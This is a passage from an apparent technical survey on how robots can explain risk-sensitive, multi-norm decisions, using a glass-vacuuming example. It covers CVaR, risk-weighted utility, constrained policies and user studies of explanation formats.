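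### What the robot could truthfully say

Each position supports a different explanation of what the robot does about the glass when the chance of injury is 0.001:

| Position | What the robot could say | What it could not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | It vacuumed because leaving the glass carried a risk of injury | That the damage to itself made any difference |
| Maximal tolerance | It left the glass because injury was not certain and vacuuming would have damaged it | That avoiding injury comes first |
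| Threshold for each act | It left the glass because the risk was below the limit | That its total risk stays below the limit |
| Threshold for each person | It left the glass because no resident faced a risk above the limit | That nobody is likely to get hurt |
| Finite weights | It left the glass because a small risk of injury counted for less than certain damage | That it would never risk an injury to avoid damage |

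Residents may well assume the claims that the robot could not make, so leaving those assumptions uncorrected could mislead them as much as stating the claims would. If robots in a thousand homes each kept one resident's risk of injury at 0.4%, within a limit of 0.5% per person, they would still injure four people on average.

Some philosophers would object that, in all these explanations, the robot breaks the injury norm only if someone steps on the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a deontologist (someone who holds that acts can be wrong regardless of their consequences) may judge that recklessly endangering a person wrongs them even if they are not harmed. Designers who agree could add a norm against exposing residents to more than a stated risk. The robot would break that norm as soon as it left the glass when the risk was higher, so it could admit the violation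 without waiting to see whether anyone walked in.

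## How can a risk-averse or randomised choice be explained?

Reward decomposition relies on ordinary averages, which let a program calculate the average penalty for violating each norm separately and then add the penalties up. This no longer works when a robot gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because whether an outcome counts as bad depends on all the norms together.

Designers have reasons to want that extra weight. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Judging each action by its worst possible outcome also fails, because a car that had to avoid every possible crash would never drive. They look for measures between the average and the worst case. The tail average (CVaR), which is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, is one measure that meets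 all their requirements.

### How much of the tail to count

In the one-step glass case with a 0.001 chance of injury, leaving the glass gives a penalty of 40,001 in one outcome out of 1,000 and a penalty of 1 in the rest. The worst 1% of outcomes are the one injury and nine of the harmless outcomes, so the tail average is (40,001 + 9)/10, or 4,001. The worst 25% are the injury and 249 harmless outcomes, which average 161. Vacuuming gives a penalty of 200 in every outcome, so its tail average is 200 whatever fraction of outcomes is used.

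A robot that considers only the worst 1% of outcomes therefore vacuums, while one that considers the worst 25% leaves the glass. The choice changes at about 20%. Nothing about the glass or the human determines the right fraction, so an explanation has to present it as the designers' decision.

The fraction also changes the switching probability, which falls from about 1 in 200 for the ordinary average to about 1 in 20,000 for the worst 1%.

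### Parts that don't add up, and a split that does

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of waking a baby, with a penalty of 1,000, and a 1% chance of staining a carpet, with a penalty of 900. The two never happen on the same trip. The tail average over the worst 1% of trips is 1,000 for the baby alone and 900 for the carpet alone, which add up to 1,900. But when both penalties are counted, the worst 1% of trips are those on which the baby wakes, so the tail average of the total is only 1,000. Listing the two separate figures as parts of that total would nearly double it.

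One of Majumdar and Pavone's requirements for a sensible measure of risk is that the risk of two costs together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Adding the separate risks can therefore overstate the combined risk but never understate it. The sum equals the combined risk if the costs rise and fall together.

Banks face the same problem when they measure the risk of all their investments and want to know how much each one contributes. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, gives a split that does add up. For the tail average, which Tasche calls expected shortfall, the program first finds the worst outcomes of the total and then averages each part within them:

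K_i = average of C_i over the worst fraction α of outcomes, ranked by total cost

Here C_i is the cost from norm i. The shares K_i add up because they are ordinary averages over the same set of outcomes. For the glass, with α at 1%, they are:

| Norm | Vacuum | Leave | Advantage of vacuuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Do not let humans come to injury | 0 | 4,000 | +4,000 |
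| Total | 200 | 4,001 | +3,801 |

The last column is a reward difference explanation (RDX). The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), derived from it as before, is that the risk of injury outweighed the damage.

Tasche derives the split from the Euler principle, a general rule that defines a part's share as the rate at which the total risk grows as that part is scaled up. If designers raised the weight on injury by 1%, the tail average for leaving the glass would rise by 40, which is 1% of 4,000. Tasche also shows that this is the only split a bank can rely on to judge whether holding slightly more of an asset would improve its return for the risk it takes. That argument matters less for robots, because they don't trade norms as a bank trades assets, but the shares still show how sensitive the total is to each weight.

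However, the shares can be unstable. On the delivery robot's worst 1% of trips, the baby's share is 1,000 and the carpet's is zero. If the penalty for a stain were 1,100 instead of 900, the carpet's share would be 1,100 and the baby's zero. With the original penalties, the shares over the worst 2% of trips are 500 for the baby and 450 for the carpet. An explanation based on the worst 1% could therefore leave out a norm that the robot is just as likely to break as the one it mentions.

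Tasche's formula also assumes that costs vary smoothly, but in the glass case 999 outcomes in 1,000 cost exactly 1. The mildest outcome in the worst 1% therefore costs 1, so a program that included every outcome at least that bad would include all of them and report 40 for injury instead of 4,000. It must include only enough of the tied outcomes to fill the 1%.

Estimating the shares from simulated runs is also difficult. In 1,000 runs, the worst 1% is ten runs, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 contains an injury. The robot would then report that injury played no part. One injury would give the correct share of 4,000, and two would give 8,000. Tasche notes that researchers in finance have found such estimates very volatile.

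Unlike component values, tail averages can show whether violations tend to happen together. Tasche divides the risk of the whole by the sum of the separate risks, and a low ratio means that the violations are mostly separate accidents. For the baby and the carpet, the ratio is 1,000/1,900, or 53%, because the two accidents never coincide. For the resident whose injury breaks two norms at once, it is 100%.

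### When earlier losses change the choice

A tail average over a whole day can make the robot's choice depend on what has already happened to it. Suppose a robot minimises its average cost over the worst 10% of days. On one day in ten, it falls down the stairs in the morning, at a cost of 1,000. Every evening it finds broken glass, with a 0.001 chance that the human gets hurt if it leaves the glass there. It has four possible policies:

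| After a fall | On other days | Average cost over the worst 10% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Vacuum | 1,200 |
| Leave | Leave | 1,392 |
| Vacuum | Leave | 1,549 |
| Leave | Vacuum | 1,041 |

The best policy is to vacuum on ordinary days and leave the glass after a fall. A day with a fall is already among the worst 10%, so only its average cost matters, and leaving the glass costs 41 on average against 200 for vacuuming. On an ordinary day, leaving the glass risks an injury that would make the day one of the worst, so the robot vacuums.

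A resident would probably find this outrageous. The glass is equally dangerous on both days, but the robot takes a greater risk of injuring the resident's feet on one of them because its morning went badly. An RDX that covered only the evening would not explain the difference in behaviour.

*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) offers a way to describe such behaviour. Its method trains a policy on a tail average, or on a mixture of several, for the whole run, then works out which fraction the policy is in effect using at each later point. In the example above, the fraction is 100% after a fall, so the robot acts on the ordinary average, and 0% on other days, so it guards against the worst case. The method uses these fractions only to explain the policy. According to Moghimi and Ku, earlier methods that used them to choose actions did not always find the best policy, although their designers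 had said they would.

Designers could instead apply the same 10% level afresh each evening. Leaving the glass would then carry a penalty of 401 and vacuuming 200, so the robot would always vacuum. Moghimi and Ku criticise such fixed rules because they often make a robot too cautious, and the resulting policy may not be the best by any consistent measure. Always vacuuming raises the average penalty over the worst 10% of days from 1,041 to 1,200. But the robot would treat identical glass identically and could explain its choice without mentioning the stairs, and these advantages may well justify the higher penalty.

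Choosing different weights does not remove the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no ordinary step-by-step reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse ways of scoring a run's total reward, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, but an ordinary reward does not depend on that amount.

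Their standard is demanding because the new reward must rank all possible runs in the same order as the risk-averse score. If designers only want one particular policy that uses neither memory nor chance, they can always write a reward that produces it. For instance, they could raise the penalty for injury until the robot vacuums. The component values would then be correct for the new reward, but they would make caution about risk look like a belief that injuries are worse.

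### Counting a small risk as a larger one

Philosophers have also asked whether it is rational to give bad outcomes extra weight. The usual theory says that a rational person maximises expected utility, which depends only on how good each outcome is and how likely it is. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a third ingredient, the person's attitude to risk. In the resulting theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

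REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(x_i or better)) × [u(x_i) − u(x_{i−1})]

The outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, and the sum starts at the second outcome. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, which makes the person cautious.

Buchak's example is a choice between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and the job has 4, so the start-up is the better choice under expected utility theory. With the risk function r(x) = x², the start-up's value falls to 3.10 while the job's stays at 4.

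The worst outcome of leaving the glass has a utility of −40,001, and there is a 0.999 chance of doing better by 40,000. With r(x) = x², the value of leaving the glass is −40,001 + 0.999² × 40,000, or about −81, instead of −41. The loss is still less than 200, so the robot leaves the glass, but the switching probability falls from 0.5% to 0.25%.

The formula is awkward to divide among norms because it adds up improvements. Easwaran (2026) shows in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that multiplying each outcome's utility by a weight and adding the products gives the same result. The weight depends on the outcome's probability and its rank among the other outcomes. Easwaran does not discuss norms, but this version is easy to split by norm because each outcome's penalty is already a sum over norms. With r(x) = x², the injury outcome has a weight of 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002.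 Injury then contributes about 80 and the dirty room 1.

A tail average also amounts to a weighted sum, with extra weight on the worst outcomes and none on the others. The rules therefore differ only in how much weight they give the injury:

| Rule | Weight on the injury | Cost of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.1% | 41 | Leave |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | 0.2% | 81 | Leave |
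| Worst 25% | 0.4% | 161 | Leave |
| Worst 1% | 10% | 4,001 | Vacuum |
| Worst case only | 100% | 40,001 | Vacuum |

The robot that looks at the worst 1% of outcomes could therefore say, "The chance of injury was one in a thousand, but I am built to treat it as seriously as one in ten." The explanation needs both numbers. Without the second, vacuuming looks like a mistake, because leaving the glass is better on average. A resident who heard only the one-in-ten figure would think the glass a hundred times more dangerous than it is.

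The weights also show a fault in the tail average. Easwaran points out that if every outcome has a positive weight, making any possible outcome better always makes the option better. This isn't true of a tail average, because it gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail. If an action carries a 1% chance of a serious injury, a robot that considers only the worst 1% of outcomes is indifferent to whether the action also breaks a vase in the other 99% of cases. Under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², breaking the vase would make the action worse.

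### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

Caution is one reason not to add up penalties in proportion. Designers may also care about fairness between people, or think that two violations together are much worse than each alone. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues several goals at once, a utility function combines the results for all the goals into a single score. The robot can apply that function before or after averaging over outcomes.

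Suppose a robot has to clean at night near two sleepers, and its score is the number of loud noises heard by whichever sleeper hears more, so lower is better. Under the first plan, one sleeper, picked at random with equal probability, hears three noises and the other hears none. Under the second plan, both hear two. If we average the noises each sleeper hears and then score the result, the first plan is better, with a score of 1.5 against 2. If we score each night and then average the scores, the second plan is better, because under the first plan someone hears three noises every night. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which the policy with the better averages scores zero every time it runs.

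*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging outcomes before scoring them when people care about results over many runs. When a single run matters, as for a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment, it recommends scoring each possible outcome first and then averaging the scores. In its commuting example, early days can make up for late ones if the employer is flexible, but each day has to be scored separately if the employer fines every late arrival.

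The resident with the broken glass is like the patient. Both live through a single outcome, and nobody experiences an eighth of an injury or 1.5 noises, so averaging the scores of single outcomes suits them better. A manufacturer with robots in thousands of homes is closer to the commuter with the flexible employer, and the resident and the manufacturer could disagree about the same robot without either being wrong.

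An explanation should also state what counts as one outcome. A resident might care about each night or about the whole year, over which the noisy nights would even out between the sleepers. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third method, which scores each time step separately and then adds the scores, making each step its own trade-off. With additive weights such as Kasenberg and Scheutz's, all three methods lead to the same policy, so explanations for their robot don't need to include the distinction.

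With other scores, the result is harder to split by norm when each outcome is scored before averaging. *A Practical Guide* shows that the score of a whole run is generally not the score so far plus the score of what follows, so the standard equation for computing values fails. A split by norm can fail for a similar reason. When both sleepers hear two noises, the score is 2. Protecting only one of them would leave it at 2, so neither norm has an obvious share. The robot can still report what each sleeper is likely to hear and how the score combines the two.

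### When the best policy is a mix

A limit on the violation probability scores the average outcome across trips, because a single trip either breaks the norm or does not. Such limits can therefore make randomising worthwhile, as in the earlier case where the robot left the glass 40% of the time. Choosing between two policies by chance can beat both of them under a limit, but not if the robot averages the scores of single outcomes, because the result then lies somewhere between the two.

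Suppose a delivery robot may break a norm against knocking things over on at most 5% of trips. The short route takes 2 minutes and has a 10% chance of a violation. The long route takes 10 minutes and has a 2% chance. The robot's best mix is to take the short route 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. The average trip then takes 7 minutes.

To explain this with component values, the robot would need a penalty for violations in place of the limit. With a penalty below 100 minutes per violation, it would always take the short route, and with a penalty above 100, it would always take the long one. Only at exactly 100 is it willing to mix:

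| Route | Time | Penalty for expected violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Long | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The two routes have the same total because the short route's advantage of 8 for time equals its disadvantage of 8 for violations. Neither outweighs the other, so no MSX exists for either route. The tie also doesn't show where the 37.5% comes from, because at this penalty every mix of the two routes has the same total.

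*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. With fixed penalties and no limits, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. So if the best policy under the limits is random, it must tie with others once penalties replace the limits. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region between them. The correct penalties make every policy equally good, including those that never visit one of the two required regions.

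The robot can still explain the limit and the mix. It can say that always taking the short route would break the limit, that always taking the long one would add three minutes to the average trip, and that 37.5% is the largest share of short trips the limit allows. It could also record each draw so that people can check that it followed the stated odds. But as with the glass, it has no further reason for its choice on a particular day.

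People may also dispute whether the robot respects the limit. Before the draw, the chance of a violation is 5%. Once the draw has selected the short route, it is 10%, twice what the limit seems to allow. Someone whose vase breaks on that trip could reasonably say that the risk was already known to be too high when the robot set off. Designers who agree should apply the limit to every trip, which rules out the short route. *A Practical Guide* takes a similar view of catastrophic risks, rejecting any randomised dam policy that might open the gates and drain the reservoir above a town, however good its other results.

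The method proposed by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues could be an alternative to drawing lots. The agent keeps adjusting the penalties while it operates, raising them when it has fallen short of a requirement and lowering them when it has done better than required. They prove that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1 and comes close to the best possible result.

For the delivery robot, the penalty would move above and below 100, and the robot would switch routes each time it crossed 100. If the penalty were 110 one morning, the long route would total 12.2 and the short one 13. The robot could then explain that avoiding violations outweighed the extra time, and that it was being stricter than usual because of recent violations. This gives people a reason for each trip, although the reason depends on the robot's past and the guarantee still covers only the long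 run.

### Do people want machines to draw lots?

Many people seem not to share Kolker and colleagues' doubts about randomness in ethical decisions, at least in some dilemmas. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports three studies with 935 participants in total.

In the first study, students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel either one person's earnings or those of two others, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. When the decision was hypothetical, 34.6% of 52 deciders let the computer choose and 55.8% cancelled one person's earnings. Among the 50 deciders whose choice involved real money, the figures were 46% and 48%. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that randomising was especially appealing when the consequences were real, but with groups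 this small, the difference between 34.6% and 46% could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, 72 other students divided 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the one who randomised, and 45.8% gave the most to the one who harmed only one person. Bodenschatz and colleagues take this as evidence that the deciders in the first study had moral reasons and were not just avoiding a decision. The ratings show that such reasons were available, but they came from different people, so they can't show what motivated the deciders.

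The third study put two scenarios to online participants in the United States. In one, a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 participants, 67.6% wanted it to kill one, and 30.6% wanted it to choose at random, even though this would raise the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.5. In the other, an algorithm had to send one specialist to either a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51.1% of 372 participants preferred a random choice. Randomising was more popular when it was unclear which option did less harm.

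These results do not transfer easily to the delivery robot. The lotteries in the studies decided who would suffer a certain harm, and giving each side an equal chance is a familiar form of fairness. The robot's draw decides how much risk to impose in order to save time. If the same family lives along both routes, the draw does not spread the risk among different people. The participants also chose a rule in advance and did not have to accept an explanation after losing a draw. Someone who would let a lottery decide which of two patients gets the specialist might still object to a robot that draws lots to use its full 5% limit.

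## Do people understand explanations of trade-offs?

A person can receive an accurate explanation of a trade-off and still not understand it. Researchers test understanding in several ways, and the results do not always agree. The easiest test asks people whether they understand the robot or trust it. A harder one asks them to describe how it decides, or to predict what it will do next. The hardest of these, correct assessment, asks them to judge whether the robot's choice suits a given set of priorities. A resident needs this last ability most, because the designers may have chosen weights that the resident would reject.

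### Reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four parts of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

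Participants first predicted the target, then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation assigned to their group. One group saw reward bars, which chart each action's component values with one bar for each of six reward types. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected those values. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

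The bars helped people notice what the agent was trying to achieve. Of the 46 participants who wrote that it tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen them. Eight participants, who had no training in AI, also spotted an error in the agent's values, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies, although it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. It had learned with Sarsa, so its values accounted for the random moves it made during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned of this fault in drSARSA.

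Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's choices varied widely between decision points and did not improve over the session. At four points, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than guessing. At one such point, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

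The group with both explanations gave the best descriptions of the agent, but at three decision points it predicted the agent's behavior worst, and the group with neither explanation predicted it best. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, and a few complained that it was confusing. The group with both explanations also needed more extra time than the bars and the maps added separately, combined. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

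### Recognising an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out which rewards had priority for an agent. They trained agents to drive on a simulated highway and to play Pac-Man, each with different reward weights. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants chose the one with the higher priority or answered that the agent was indifferent.

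The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw either situations that the agent often met or a policy summary, a selection of situations in which the choice of action made the most difference to the expected reward. In each condition, one of the two groups also saw reward bars.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both games (p < 0.001 for Pac-Man, p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway). Summaries without bars helped only in Pac-Man. Adding a summary to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when two priorities were close. For the driving agent with rewards of 8 and 5, people were right 55% of the time with bars and a summary, and 44% with bars and common situations. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference could be due to chance. Without bars, people were right 26% of the time with a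 summary and 18% with common situations.

Two features of the design make the bars' advantage harder to interpret. People with bars saw still images, while people without them watched short videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well, because participants could often read the answer off the chart.

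The agents had also learned with HRA, which calculates each component value as though the agent will pursue that reward alone. People may therefore have identified the priorities correctly from bars that were poor estimates of what the agent would earn. People can use such bars to tell a fast driver from a cautious one, but a resident who wants to know how much risk the robot took needs more accurate estimates.

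A follow-up added a view of what would have happened otherwise. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made videos that show the agent's path beside the path it would have taken after its second-best action. They used the highway again, with 115 participants who each saw one type of explanation and 49 who saw all three types that included bars or these videos. The scores are the share of priorities that participants identified correctly:

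| What participants saw | 115 participants, one type each | 49 participants, all three types |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary only | 31% | Not tested |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of both paths | 42% | 40% |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination of bars and videos was significantly better than either alone. But 53% of the people who tried all three ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos first. In the larger study, the group with only a summary had the lowest score and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

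Videos for the glass example would have to be chosen carefully, because seven out of eight would show an empty room if the robot left the glass for one step. A set of eight videos, one of which shows the human stepping on the glass, would keep the right proportion. Amitai and colleagues did not test such sets, since each of their videos showed a single continuation.

People may recognise an agent's priorities and still be unable to act on that knowledge. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested altered game images that would have made an agent choose a different action. The images helped participants understand the agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a given task.

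### Explaining a plan by its best alternatives

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents explanations designed for people who have to make that sort of judgment. In its example, a robot drives through a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, it combines its objectives in a sum with fixed weights. The explanation compares the robot's whole policy with other policies, whereas a reward difference explanation (RDX) compares single actions.

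The program looks for Pareto-optimal alternatives, which are policies that no other policy beats on one objective without being worse on another. It finds them as follows:

1. Calculate what the robot's policy is expected to achieve on each objective, such as a trip of 10 minutes.
2. Pick one objective, *i*, and set a target θ_i that is better than the current value.
3. Find the policy with the lowest cost C^(i) that meets the target.
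4. Repeat for the other objectives.

The cost in step 3 keeps the robot's usual weights k_j for every objective except *i*:

C^(i) = Σ_{j≠i} k_j C_j + k′_i C_i

Here C_j is the cost from objective *j*, and k′_i is a small weight. The target requires an improvement on objective *i*, so the search mainly has to find the policy that worsens the other objectives least. The small weight ensures that the program also includes any further improvement on *i* that doesn't worsen the others.

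Setting the target for improvement takes some judgment, because a target only slightly better than the current value may produce an alternative too similar to teach people anything, while no policy may reach one that is too ambitious. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the program miss the target at a penalty, as long as the alternative still improves on the robot's policy. They also exclude randomised policies, partly because these are harder to describe and partly because the robot makes the trip only once.

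The robot then fills in a template that states what the alternative would improve and worsen, by how much, and that the improvement is not worth the loss. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the robot cannot improve an objective, it states that the current value is the best possible.

In the one-step glass case, the robot could fill in the template like this: "I could avoid damage to myself by leaving the glass. However, this would raise the expected number of injuries by 0.125 and leave the floor dirty for one step. I decided not to do that because avoiding the damage is not worth the extra injuries and the dirty floor."

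The RDX for the same choice gives an advantage of 5,000 for injury, which already includes the designers' weight. The template gives 0.125 injuries, so residents can apply their own weight and see whether they agree. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts how often each level occurs, such as five locations where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. A robot could describe graded injuries the same way, with separate figures for scratches and deep cuts.

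### Can people tell when the robot's priorities differ from theirs?

To test the explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each participant a set of priorities in the form of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel. Participants then saw three delivery routes proposed by the robot and judged whether each was the best available route at those prices. Half of the routes were the best available, and the robot had planned the rest with different priorities. The researchers recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers.

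Of the remaining 99 participants, 49 were in a control group that saw each route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 saw the same information plus one to three alternatives, explained with the template.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct assessment by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The odds were lower when the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, at 0.36 times the odds for matching priorities (0.19 to 0.70). Sukkerd and colleagues describe the first result as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not the same as chances. Their regression implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

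| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, a typical participant could barely tell whether the robot's route was the best one, accepting it 68% of the time when it was and 56% of the time when it was not. With an explanation, they accepted 89% of the best routes and only 25% of the others.

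Explanations also raised participants' confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But participants were about equally confident whether or not the robot shared their priorities, even though they made more mistakes when it did not. So someone with a badly configured robot may feel as sure of their judgment as someone whose robot has the right weights.

This is the strongest evidence that explaining trade-offs helps people, because the task had a correct answer and the control group already knew what the robot's route would achieve. Much of the benefit came from the alternatives, since participants could score an alternative and compare it with the robot's route. If an alternative scores better, the robot's route cannot be the best, but if none does, there may still be a better route that the program did not show.

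The setting was also unusually clear-cut. The researchers told participants exactly what each objective was worth, and the participants had passed a test on applying those prices. Few residents could say how many dollars of damage to a robot would balance a 12.5% chance of a cut foot, and some would object to being asked.

### From 0.8 collisions to one time in eight

Participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' study read risks in the form "the expected number of collisions is 0.8", which could mean one collision on 80% of trips or eight collisions on one trip in ten. They only had to multiply 0.8 by the penalty for a collision to answer correctly, so their success does not show that they understood how likely a collision was.

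Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that people who compare policies only by their expected values can also miss differences in what happens under each policy. For example, one cleaning robot might take a small risk every night and another a large risk once a month, with the same expected number of injuries over the year. Mone and colleagues propose tools that highlight such differences for the person choosing a policy.

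Some evidence suggests that people prefer percentages to raw values. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, showed people eight robot actions, each with a short explanation. The explanation cited either the action's Q-value or its chance of success, such as a 65.6% chance of reaching the goal. The analysis covered 183 participants, who rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

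The 84 participants who knew least about machine learning rated Q-values 1.94 on average and percentages 7.56. The 22 who knew most rated them 7.33 and 8.36. The first group also slightly preferred explanations that compared two actions, rating percentages 7.88 on average in a comparison and 7.25 alone.

People can rate a percentage as useful without understanding it, and Cruz and colleagues leave tests of comprehension for future work. They also compared percentages only with numbers that mean nothing to most people, so their result does not contradict Miller's finding that explanations that cite causes work better than ones that cite probabilities. Apart from 0%, the lowest chance in their examples was 38.4%, while a robot that explains norm violations may have to describe chances of one in a thousand.

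The same fact about the glass can take several forms:

| Format | The robot's explanation of leaving the glass for one step | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Component value | "Leaving the glass had a value of −5,000 for injury." | How much comes from the chance and how much from the severity |
| Expected number | "Leaving the glass would have caused 0.125 injuries on average." | Whether one injury is likely or several are possible |
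| Single-event probability | "There was a 12.5% chance that you would get hurt." | Which cases the percentage refers to |
| Frequency | "If I left glass like this 80 times, you would get hurt about 10 times." | Whether the 80 cases are really alike |
| Icon array | Eight small pictures of the room, with the human stepping on the glass in one | Which of the eight pictures will come true |

None of the studies in this section tested frequencies or icon arrays, so the table compares what the formats state, not how well people understand them. A single-event probability describes something that either happens or does not, so a resident who stayed out of the room cannot match 12.5% to anything they saw. A frequency refers to a group of similar cases, so the resident can ask whether tonight was one of them.

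If the robot estimated the chance by watching, it could say, "In the 80 steps I watched, you came into this room 10 times." The resident would get the same one-in-eight figure, and would also learn where it came from and how little data it was based on.

Natural frequencies, which count cases and then count subgroups within them, become more useful when injuries differ in severity. Suppose again that one injury in ten is a severed artery and the rest are scratches. With percentages, the resident has to multiply the 12.5% chance of an injury by the 10% chance that an injury is severe to find the 1.25% chance of a severed artery. With natural frequencies, the resident is told that 800 cases would bring 100 injuries, of which 90 would be scratches and 10 would be severed arteries, and doesn't need to multiply.

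Very small risks are also hard to present clearly. An icon array needs 1,000 pictures to show a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, and a grid of 200 by 200 to show a chance of 1 in 40,000. Risks written as "1 in X" are awkward to compare because a larger X means a smaller risk. The robot could avoid this by keeping the second number fixed: "The risk was 1 in 1,000, and I would have vacuumed at 5 in 1,000."

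A robot explaining one night's choice should give the risk for that night. If it makes the same choice every night, it should also give the risk over a year, since small nightly risks add up.

Even a resident who understands the number may weigh it differently from the robot. According to *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people systematically give rare bad events more weight than their probability warrants. The paper studies robots that learn people's priorities from their choices between uncertain outcomes. In preliminary experiments with risk-sensitive preferences, a robot that allowed for this tendency learned the priorities considerably better than one that assumed people use plain averages.

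Disagreement with a robot's decision is poor evidence that someone misunderstood the explanation. A resident told of a one-in-a-thousand risk may read the number correctly and still want the robot to vacuum. A clearer format will not change that resident's mind, and designers should not treat the disagreement as a failure of the explanation.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Ratings are easier to collect than tests with correct answers, and many studies rely on them. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of understanding or confidence show only people's opinions, not whether an explanation works in practice.

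A later experiment supports them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
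|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated their understanding of the description of the next action almost as highly as their understanding of the video, but their accuracy with the description was close to chance. For all four explanations, participants who rated their understanding higher were no more accurate.

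The poor result for reward forecasts suggests that people may also struggle with the timelines of violations described earlier. People did well with the forecast for only one goal, losing a life, which they identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. If a robot's norms carried only penalties, every forecast would be negative and the sign would not help people tell the norms apart. However, the forecasts did not name the source of each reward, so a timeline with a separate, labelled line for each norm might be much easier to read.

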